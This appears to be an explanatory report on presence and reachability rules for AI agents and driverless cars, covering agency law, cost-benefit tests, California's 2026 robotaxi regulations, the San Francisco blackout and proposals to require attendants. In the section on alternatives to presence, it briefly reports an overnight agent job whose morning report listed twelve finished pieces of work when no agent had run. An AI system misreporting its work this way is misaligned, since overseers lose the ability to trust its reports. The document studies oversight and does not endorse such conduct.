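# Rules for AI agents acting while their principal is absent

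## What it means for the responsible person to be present, reachable or absent

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on somebody's behalf, such as paying bills, editing files, filling in forms or sending messages. Most agents can do this with nobody watching, but some laws and product rules let a machine act only while a responsible person is watching or can answer a call within a set time. Such rules apply to some drones and trading algorithms, lawmakers have proposed them for robotaxis, and AI companies have built them into browser and coding agents.

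The owner of a small wholesaler might have an agent match the day's invoices to orders each night, pay the ones that match, and write to suppliers about the rest. She is present if she sits at a screen that shows each payment as the agent makes it and has a button to stop everything. She is reachable if she goes home with her phone on, having told the agent to call before it does anything unusual and promised to answer within ten minutes. She is absent if she switches the phone off and goes to sleep.

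The *principal* is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and who answers for what it does. For a robotaxi, this is the operating company, not the passenger. A principal is *present* when watching the agent as it acts, or in a position to watch, with the means to stop it. A principal is *reachable* when not watching but able to take a call and act on it within a stated time, such as when at home with the phone on. A principal is *absent* when neither present nor reachable before the action takes effect, such as when asleep. An owner who answers in ten minutes is therefore reachable for a payment scheduled for the next morning but absent for one that clears in two seconds.

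A *presence rule* allows an action only while a responsible person is present, and a *reachability rule* allows it only while that person can be reached within a set time. Either rule needs a *fallback*, which is what the agent does when it needs a person and no one answers. For example, an agent that pays invoices might stop for the night, hold a doubtful payment and continue with the rest, or make the payment anyway if it is under $200.

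### Why a presence rule needs a reason

People usually delegate so they can be elsewhere, and the law of agency has long assumed this. In California, an agent may do whatever is "necessary or proper and usual, in the ordinary course of business", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2319*. The old codes do contain something like a reachability rule, but it applies only when problems arise. Indian Kanoon's *Section 214 in The Indian Contract Act, 1872* requires an agent to use all reasonable diligence to contact the principal "in cases of difficulty". Section 2320 in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lets an agent disobey instructions if doing so is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to contact the principal. In an emergency, the common law even allows a person who holds someone else's property to bind the owner without any authority. A textbook extract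 from Thomson Reuters gives four conditions for this "agency of necessity", including that contacting the owner is impossible or extraordinarily difficult.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, cite Peter Drucker's account of management, in which the manager sets goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the work, and assesses the result. Their own example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she reviews each reply before it goes out, she has a queue of decisions to make and has delegated very little. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the selling point of an agent is that it keeps working when the user stops watching.

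A presence rule therefore requires something that people don't normally require when they delegate, so it needs a justification. One possible justification is that software agents differ from employees. A manager can ask an employee whether she sees why an instruction matters, and correct her if she doesn't. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no professional upbringing to draw on, and that talking to it may not change how it behaves next time. These differences are a good reason to distrust an agent's unstated assumptions, but they don't show that somebody must watch it. Baum and colleagues conclude that the principal should instead write the assumptions down in advance.

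### What the person is there to do

Policymakers who put a person "in the loop" rarely say what that person is meant to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) makes this criticism and lists nine possible roles, some of them unrelated to accuracy, such as preserving a job or slowing the machine down. For an agent working alone, five roles matter most.

The most obvious reason to have a person present is to notice errors. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The reviewers probably helped, although the cases they saw may have differed from the rest, and 44% is still a high error rate.

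Someone also has to stop the error, which requires a working control and accurate information about what is happening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators themselves uncovered the reactor core because a faulty instrument showed an open valve as closed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that emergency switches and rollbacks will help much when an agent's actions are irreversible.

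A person can supply judgement that the machine lacks. For example, the owner may know that a supplier's office burned down on Tuesday, which explains the new bank account on its invoice. She can also speak immediately to third parties, such as an angry supplier on the phone or a police officer beside a stalled robotaxi.

The remaining job is to bear responsibility, and being present can expose a person to unfair blame. When the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017, ten sailors died. The bridge display showed which station had control of the steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide and went on buying a modified version of the same navigation system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink, who calls a person in this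 position a "liability sponge" because they take the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of the same scapegoating. A principal can also be responsible while absent. On Baum and colleagues' account, she must answer for the agent because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand, even if she was asleep while it acted.

Of these jobs, only noticing a problem strictly requires someone to be watching. The owner can make judgements, reassure a supplier or order a stop by phone, as long as something else has alerted them to the problem.

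### Being there, paying attention and having time

An owner who has fallen asleep in front of the screen still counts as "present" under the definition. A rule can require her to be there, but it can't easily make her pay attention. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments, beginning with Norman Mackworth's in 1948. People who watch for occasional signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, and the decline is robust after the first half hour. Mackworth found that a break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites research that found trained lifeguards get worse at spotting trouble within ten minutes of continuous watching.

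An attentive person can still look at the wrong thing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in one line of its execution. It recommends measuring what overseers detect, how fast they act and how well the system recovers, not just whether an approval button exists.

How long a person has to intervene depends mostly on the action. *Time to irreversible harm* is the time between the start of a bad action and the point when nobody can undo it. If an agent makes a wrong payment and the bank holds payments until morning, the owner has hours to stop it. If the payment clears at once, even an owner who is watching can't stop it. The person may also simply be in the bathroom, as Crootof and colleagues point out.

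### A cost test

A legal test for precautions like this comes from a 1947 case about an absent attendant. In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier along with five others, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with a cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is at fault if B is less than P times L. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, note that writers on law and economics treat this as the first cost-benefit test for negligence, but argue that Hand's own use of it differs somewhat from the modern version.

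The formula has no term for whether the precaution works, but Hand considered separately whether a bargee on board would have prevented each harm. The bargee would not have prevented the breakaway, because the two men who checked the ropes would have ignored him. But he would have gone below, found the leak and called to the tugs nearby, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. So the barge's owner recovered in full for the collision and bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

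For agents it helps to make that term explicit. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the cost if the harm stands, q the chance that the person catches it in time, and c the cost per action of requiring the person, including the work that does not get done as a result. Without the person, each action carries an expected harm of p × H. With the person, this falls to p × (1 − q) × H, and the principal pays c. The requirement pays for itself when

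p × q × H > c.

The chance q equals the chance of noticing the bad action multiplied by the chance of then responding before the harm is irreversible. If either chance is close to zero, so is q.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wholesaler's agent takes 1,000 actions a night, that 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and that each harmful action costs $50,000. The expected harm is then $5,000 a night. A night supervisor costs $1,000, so supervision saves money only if q, the share of expected harm the supervisor prevents, is above 0.2.

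| Chance of catching the harm in time (q) | Harm prevented per night | Cost per night | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $500 | $1,000 | $500 worse off |
| 0.2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Break-even |
| 0.9 | $4,500 | $1,000 | $3,500 better off |

A supervisor who notices 70% of harmful payments is worth the $1,000 a night she costs the wholesaler if she can stop at least 29% of those in time. If payments clear instantly, she can't stop any of them and isn't worth the cost.

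A high q is hard to justify here, because this supervisor would see one harmful action every ten nights on average, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a classic experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people become more inclined to say no target is present as targets get rarer, with no detectable difference between novices and professionals. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed the misses mostly to mind wandering.

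It is uncertain how far this carries over to a night of invoices. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled used targets in 2 to 5% of trials, not 0.01%. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may point to publication bias. Feedback after every trial made the effect stronger, but a night supervisor seldom gets any. Still, the direction of the effect weakens the case for presence rules. As an agent improves, p falls, and q may well fall too, while the supervisor's wage stays the same. If only 1 action in 100,000 were harmful, expected harm would be $500 a night, and even a supervisor who prevented all of it would cost twice what she saved.

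### Alternatives to presence

Being reachable is the closest substitute for being present. It demands less of the owner, who can sleep until the phone rings, but it relies on the agent or another program to notice when the owner is needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but adds that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

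*Advance limits* are bounds on price, place, time or type of action that the principal sets beforehand and that apply even when she is absent. The wholesaler might cap each payment at $2,000 and block payments to any bank account less than a month old. The cap lowers H and the block lowers p. Baum and colleagues would add escalation conditions, so that the limits also determine when the agent has to call.

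Automatic checks can detect problems faster than any person, but they help little if the checker misses the same problems as the agent. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that only 4 clearly described independent checking, while 37 clearly described monitoring records. Developers may run checks they don't disclose, so these counts are evidence only of what they publish.

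The principal can also make actions reversible, for example by holding every payment until 9 a.m., which gives a slow human time to respond. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that the system hold only the doubtful action and carry on with whatever does not depend on it. Anthropic estimated from nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, a night of 1,000 actions would contain eight irreversible ones, and asking a person about eight is much easier than asking about all 1,000. But Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where actions are easy to undo. The irreversible share would surely be higher for an agent that pays bills.

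Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards takes the least effort, but it catches mistakes too late unless the action can be reversed. It helps the owner set better limits for the next night. The review also depends on an accurate record. Yuvanelis (2026), in *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?*, describes an overnight job that was supposed to start coding agents and report on their work. One night no agent started, but the morning report listed twelve pieces of finished work waiting for him.

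### What the test leaves out

The test uses averages, so it treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 the same as a 1 in 10 million chance of losing $50 million. Both average $5 per action, but only the larger loss would bankrupt the wholesaler. Nor is anyone likely to know the smaller probability with any confidence.

It also doesn't specify whose losses count. An agent may cancel another passenger's booking or alter a colleague's records, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, and the person affected, who never agreed to the risk, may get no notice and have no way to correct it. An owner who counts only her own losses in H will supervise too little, and the obvious fix is to include everyone's losses.

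*Just Strict Liability* argues that handing the care of other people to machines can wrong them even when it is efficient and low-risk, because it treats them as unworthy of human attention. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want a person involved even where p × q × H is smaller than c. But the argument only supports involving someone who engages with the case, since a bored supervisor scrolling past a thousand payments gives the supplier no more care than the program did.

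## California's rules for robotaxis with nobody at the wheel

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, and the company's staff may be hundreds or thousands of miles away. California lets companies run such cars if they first complete a series of tests and then keep people reachable. The state rewrote its rules in April 2026, four months after a power cut in San Francisco showed how hard it can be to reach those people.

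### What the car decides and when it asks for help

The software does all the driving, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* calls the "dynamic driving task". This includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The software drives only in conditions that the company has declared beforehand, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

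When the software can't resolve a situation with enough confidence, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a *remote assistant*, who may give the car information, advice or a new goal, or tell it to end the trip. A *remote driver* does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. The California DMV matched both definitions to an engineering standard after companies objected to its draft, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

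Losing contact with a remote driver leaves a car with no driver, which is more serious than losing contact with a remote assistant, who only gives advice. Most companies therefore stress that their staff do not drive. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, told the US Senate that Aurora's assistants cannot control its driverless trucks. If no assistant answers, the truck performs a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla is an exception, since its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

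When a robotaxi can't continue a trip, it falls back to a "minimal risk condition", which the regulation defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers commercial service, asks companies to explain how a failing car would move away from the traffic lanes, but only "to the extent practicable". A car stopped in the middle of a junction can therefore be in a minimal risk condition, which may be safe for its passengers but could block an ambulance.

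### The permits adopted in April 2026

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They replaced rules from 2018 and allowed heavy driverless trucks in the state. A company that wants to run vehicles with nobody aboard must obtain three permits in sequence.

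| Permit | Person in the driver's seat | Test miles needed first, ordinary car | Test miles needed first, heavy truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | None on public roads | None on public roads |
| Driverless testing | No | 50,000 with a driver | 500,000 with a driver |
| Deployment without a driver | No | A further 50,000 without a driver | A further 500,000 without a driver |

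Vehicles that can't exceed 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles at each step. Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles outside California. Companies may not charge the public for rides during testing. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules don't change, according to Inside Global Tech.

Under the first permit's presence rule, the test driver must sit in the driver's seat, supervise the car and be able to take over immediately. The other two permits replace this with a form of reachability rule. The car must have a communication link to remote staff, and the company must continuously monitor the link and the car's condition, but nobody has to watch each car's journey.

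The required mileages are modest. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Fifty thousand miles is less than a thousandth of that. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and this probably matters more than the mileage. Test miles mostly show how a car drives, so a company could complete them with a handful of cars and never learn what happens when hundreds need help at once.

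### Remote staff, the emergency line and the power to restrict

Remote drivers face stricter requirements than remote assistants. Each driver needs a DMV permit and must have held a valid licence for three years, with no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that hurt anyone and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence and must complete training and certification for each type of request that the company assigns. The DMV confirmed to the Assembly that an assistant's licence can come from another country.

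The regulations set no staffing ratio, but a company must describe how it decides how many assistants to have available. Its safety case must cover response times and signal delays, though no provision sets a maximum time for answering a car's own request for help.

From 1 July 2026, a company applying to run driverless cars must certify that it has a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials, open whenever its cars are on public roads. Staff must answer within 30 seconds and have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, so a call centre that only takes messages would not comply. An official standing beside a car must also be able to reach one of these staff within 30 seconds through a voice device. The legislature had ordered an emergency line in a 2024 statute, well before the blackout.

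Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, a kind of kill function, and to bring it to a controlled stop in its path. They must also be able to let an official move the car, or to move it as the official directs. If officials declare an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to send its fleet an order to leave or avoid the area, though the cars may take longer to clear the streets.

The DMV can now also penalize a company without suspending its permit. It can reduce the company's fleet, service area or hours, or require a test driver or support staff aboard, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The restriction ends once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. California can thus require a person aboard the robotaxis of companies it has reason to distrust, while some legislators want that requirement for every robotaxi.

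### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., the company told The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and at first they mostly did. But the software could also send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. By evening these requests were arriving faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars waited at junctions.

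Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The Assembly's paper reports that they also stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. That is about one long stop for every four dark signals crossed, although some of the stops may not have been at dark signals.

City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor contacted Waymo's executives directly and reached them almost immediately.

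The delays also affected people who weren't using robotaxis. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to be a count of stops, since only about half that many cars were in the area.

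At a January meeting, Waymo's representative declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company later gave the count to the Public Utilities Commission.

That night, Waymo's cars couldn't reach its assistants, and the city couldn't reach the company. Waymo told supervisors that the same surge of requests had slowed its responses to both. The new 30-second limit covers only calls from officials, so in another blackout a company could answer every dispatcher on time while its cars waited ten minutes for advice.

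The new reporting rules have a similar gap. Companies must send the DMV monthly reports of "vehicle immobilizations", but a stop counts only if the car can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. A 20-minute stop that blocks a junction doesn't count if the car then gets its answer and drives on. Under that definition, the reports would probably have included the 63 retrievals, but they would have left out most of the 1,593 stops.

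### Why a staffing ratio fails when every car calls at once

Waymo reported in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That could be more than enough on an ordinary day. Waymo may have had a different number working on the night of the blackout.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each car sends one request every two hours and that an assistant takes 30 seconds to answer it. The fleet then sends 1,500 requests an hour, enough to occupy 12.5 assistants on average. Because the cars run into trouble independently, the fleet would rarely need more than 25 assistants at once. A company with 70 could reasonably think it had more than enough.

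In a blackout, the cars all have the same problem at once. Suppose 800 cars are in the dark area, each takes six minutes to drive from one dead signal to the next, and each asks for confirmation at every one. Suppose each answer now takes a minute because the junctions are crowded and harder to judge. Answering every request without delay would take about 114 assistants. The rest of the fleet still occupies nine of the 70 assistants, so only 61 are free, and a queue forms.

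The queue stops growing once enough cars are stuck in it, because a waiting car can't send another request. With these numbers, it settles at about 370 cars, each waiting about six minutes. After its turn, each car drives to the next dark signal and joins the queue again.

An outage that caught 200 cars would need only about 29 of the same 61 assistants. This fits Waymo's account that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. A company can therefore handle several small outages without learning that a larger one will overwhelm it.

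The company could hire more people, but most of them would have little to do on other days. It could also arrange for extra staff to log in during an emergency, or pull cars off the road before the queue builds up. The cheapest remedy may be to send fewer requests. If the 800 cars sent a request at only every fourth dark signal, about 32 assistants could keep up. Waymo did something similar by starting to give its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told supervisors that it had trained more of its hotline staff and would sort urgent problems from minor ones.

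I would be wrong to treat fewer requests as free, since some confirmation checks may prevent collisions.

Waymo has not published how often an assistant's answer changes what a car does, so outsiders can't tell how much the checks improved safety, but the checks did some harm on the night of the blackout.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. He seems right, because an earthquake could also damage the network that connects the cars to their remote assistants. The regulations require companies to describe what happens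 when that link fails, but a description doesn't prove that the cars would respond as planned.

### Signal delay and Senator Markey's investigation

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, about their remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* sets out five findings:

- All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles.
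- Only Waymo uses assistants overseas.
- Only Waymo has a substantial share of assistants without a US driving licence. Its overseas staff, about half the total, need only a local one.
- Signal delays vary widely between companies, and no federal standard limits them.
- Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin casts doubt on this.

The refusal to disclose how often cars need help is the most serious of these. Without that number, nobody outside a company can do the staffing calculation above, even if the company reveals how many assistants it has.

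Waymo reported a one-way signal delay of 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. That difference could matter for a remote driver, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An assistant advising a stationary car takes far longer than the extra tenth of a second to look at the picture and think, so the difference hardly matters. In the blackout, cars waited for minutes because no assistant was free, and a faster connection would not have changed that.

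Delayed images can still mislead a remote assistant if the scene is changing. May Mobility reported a typical delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. A limit on the worst case would therefore be more useful than a limit on the average.

### When the remote assistant is wrong

In the Austin incident, an assistant answered promptly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

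At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

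Waymo had told federal regulators a month earlier that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software after similar incidents. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and has since begun looking at another Austin school bus incident, from 25 March, according to Talk 1370.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked a US licence or received outdated pictures over a slow connection. A missing licence looks unlikely, since the assistant was in Michigan and Waymo's exception applies to staff overseas. The NTSB's account doesn't establish whether the pictures were late or unclear, or whether the assistant misread them.

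A car requests help when its software is unsure, which is when the software is least able to detect a wrong answer. This is a deeper problem with the companies' assurance that their software can reject bad advice. The software can easily reject advice to drive into a wall, but it is much less likely to reject a mistaken "No" to a question it could not answer itself.

The cost test in the previous section assumed that a person either catches a harmful action or makes no difference. Here a person may have turned a safe action into a dangerous one, so the test needs another term. Let e be the chance that the person turns a harmless action into a harmful one. Involving the person is then worthwhile only if

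p × q × H − (1 − p) × e × H > c.

When the car's software is usually right, even a small error rate among the assistants who advise it matters a great deal. Suppose the car alone would handle 95 of 100 doubtful cases correctly. An assistant who corrects four of its five mistakes but spoils three of the 95 good decisions prevents one mistake overall. If the assistant spoils five, the car would do better alone.

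For school buses, a limit set in advance looks better than having the car ask a remote assistant. A car that detects what may be a loading school bus could stay where it is until the bus retracts its arms or drives off, and the company could prevent a remote assistant from overruling that. Waiting by mistake would usually delay the car by a minute or two, but if an assistant wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a bus was loading, the car could kill a child. The same limit would work poorly at dark traffic lights, where waiting cars can block a city's streets.

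Remote staff are still useful for other jobs. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Software might be able to do both, but a person can also answer the dispatcher's questions.

### Germany, Britain and China

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, and the Act does not specify how many vehicles one person may supervise. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people and bring itself to a safe stop if the connection fails. The duty to refuse addresses the danger that appeared in Austin, but it depends on the vehicle recognising the danger.

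Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle with no "user in charge" to have a licensed operator, a company responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act leaves details such as staffing to later regulations, and the government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

China has gone furthest towards setting a fixed ratio of remote staff to vehicles. National guidelines from December 2023 allow fully automated taxis to use remote safety staff in designated areas, with the city government's consent, if there is at least one person for every three vehicles. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. A blackout like San Francisco's would cause far shorter queues, but Waymo would be paying more than 900 extra people on every ordinary day, when most of them would have almost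 nothing to do.

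## Proposals to put a person back in the robotaxi

California lets a company run its cars with nobody aboard once they have completed their test miles. In September 2026, four members of the Minneapolis City Council proposed banning this in their city. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the draft ordinance, which required a licensed driver in each car to act as "safety monitor". The monitor had to have "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration" and earn at least the minimum wage.

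The ordinance's sponsors wanted to make the cars safer and keep rideshare drivers in work. Minnesota has no law written for driverless cars, and its traffic rules are generally written for cars with a driver who can be held responsible for a crash. Council member Robin Wonsley called the ordinance "very basic protection" while the city worked out a fuller set of rules, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Waymo, which has been testing in the city with people behind the wheel, called it a "de facto ban" and said robotaxis benefit people who can't drive.

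The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. He had called it "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to overrule the city. It is unclear whether Minnesota cities have the power to regulate driverless cars, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). On 15 October, seven members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed. The sponsors promised to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). The ordinance was not due to take effect until October 2027, so a second attempt could still meet that date.

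### Other proposals, and cars with no steering wheel

A Minnesota bill, *HF 4216* (2026), would have banned commercial driverless service until an advisory board had studied its effects on workers and small businesses. After that, each vehicle carrying passengers or goods would have needed a licensed operator in the driver's seat, able to take over or shut the vehicle off. This requirement would not have covered a robotaxi driving empty to its next customer, since it carries neither passengers nor goods. The bill did not pass in the spring.

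Rogelberg reports that no other US city has proposed a measure like Minneapolis's. However, according to *'Attack on our way of life'*, Boston's council has considered requiring a human safety operator aboard and put off a vote after a hearing. Washington, D.C. already allows testing only with a safety driver and prohibits commercial service, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A bill heard in July would open a route to commercial service, so D.C. may drop its safety-driver rule while other cities debate adopting one.

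The federal government, which regulates how vehicles are built, is making it harder to put a driver back. On 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) cleared Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox to charge for rides in cars with no steering wheel, though Zoox still needs state and local approval. A month earlier the agency had proposed letting robotaxis omit the brake pedal too, a rule that ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) described as still pending. An attendant could sit in one of a Zoox's four inward-facing seats but could not steer, so neither Minnesota proposal would allow the car.

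Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox had offered promises without data. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, replied in effect that the old standards assumed a human driver because nobody writing them had imagined anything else. That is a good reason to drop the steering wheel requirement for a car that drives well, but it doesn't show that a Zoox drives well.

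### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo itself publishes the newest comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

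| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

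The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates, and excludes freeways. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

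*Rise of the machines*, an independent study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result. The researchers read company reports of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Driverless Waymo cars were involved in 64 of the crashes that met this standard, over about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). That rate is 68% below the rate for human drivers.

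The two comparisons differ widely in some cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, they found a slightly higher crash rate than that of human drivers, though from a small sample, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. The institute's count includes crashes that hurt nobody, and its human benchmark covers the whole urban area without Waymo's weighting, so the figures need not contradict each other. The size of the advantage depends heavily on which crashes are counted and which benchmark is used. Waymo's cars probably do crash less than people, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

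Neither comparison settles whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. American drivers kill somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles, so they would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and a difference from three could easily be luck. The human averages also include drunk and exhausted drivers, whom a robotaxi company would not hire as attendants. The figures cover only Waymo, so they are no evidence that a Zoox or a Tesla is safe, and most other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate.

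### The comparison that nobody has made

These studies compare a car that drives itself with a person who drives alone. The Minneapolis ordinance would create a third arrangement, in which software drives and a person watches. Judging it would require crash rates for the same robotaxi with and without an attendant.

Of the 89 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting to the police, 25 happened with a human supervisor aboard. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless cars, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for the supervised cars.

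Test data from California allow a rougher comparison of cars with and without drivers. According to the California State Assembly, companies drove more than nine million test miles there in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver. A researcher could match those miles to crash reports, but the comparison would be misleading because companies put drivers in the cars they trust least, such as those running new software or operating in a new city. Cars with drivers could therefore crash more often even if the drivers prevented many crashes.

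A fair test would assign attendants to cars at random and run the cars with and without attendants on the same software, streets and hours. It would also have to be very large, because crashes are now so rare. It would need about 70 million miles with attendants and 70 million without to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of Waymo's injury crashes at the 5% significance level. Waymo's fleet had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and it covers about 50 million in a quarter, so the test would take the whole fleet most of a year. If attendants prevented only a fifth of injury crashes, the test would need more than 500 million miles in each group.

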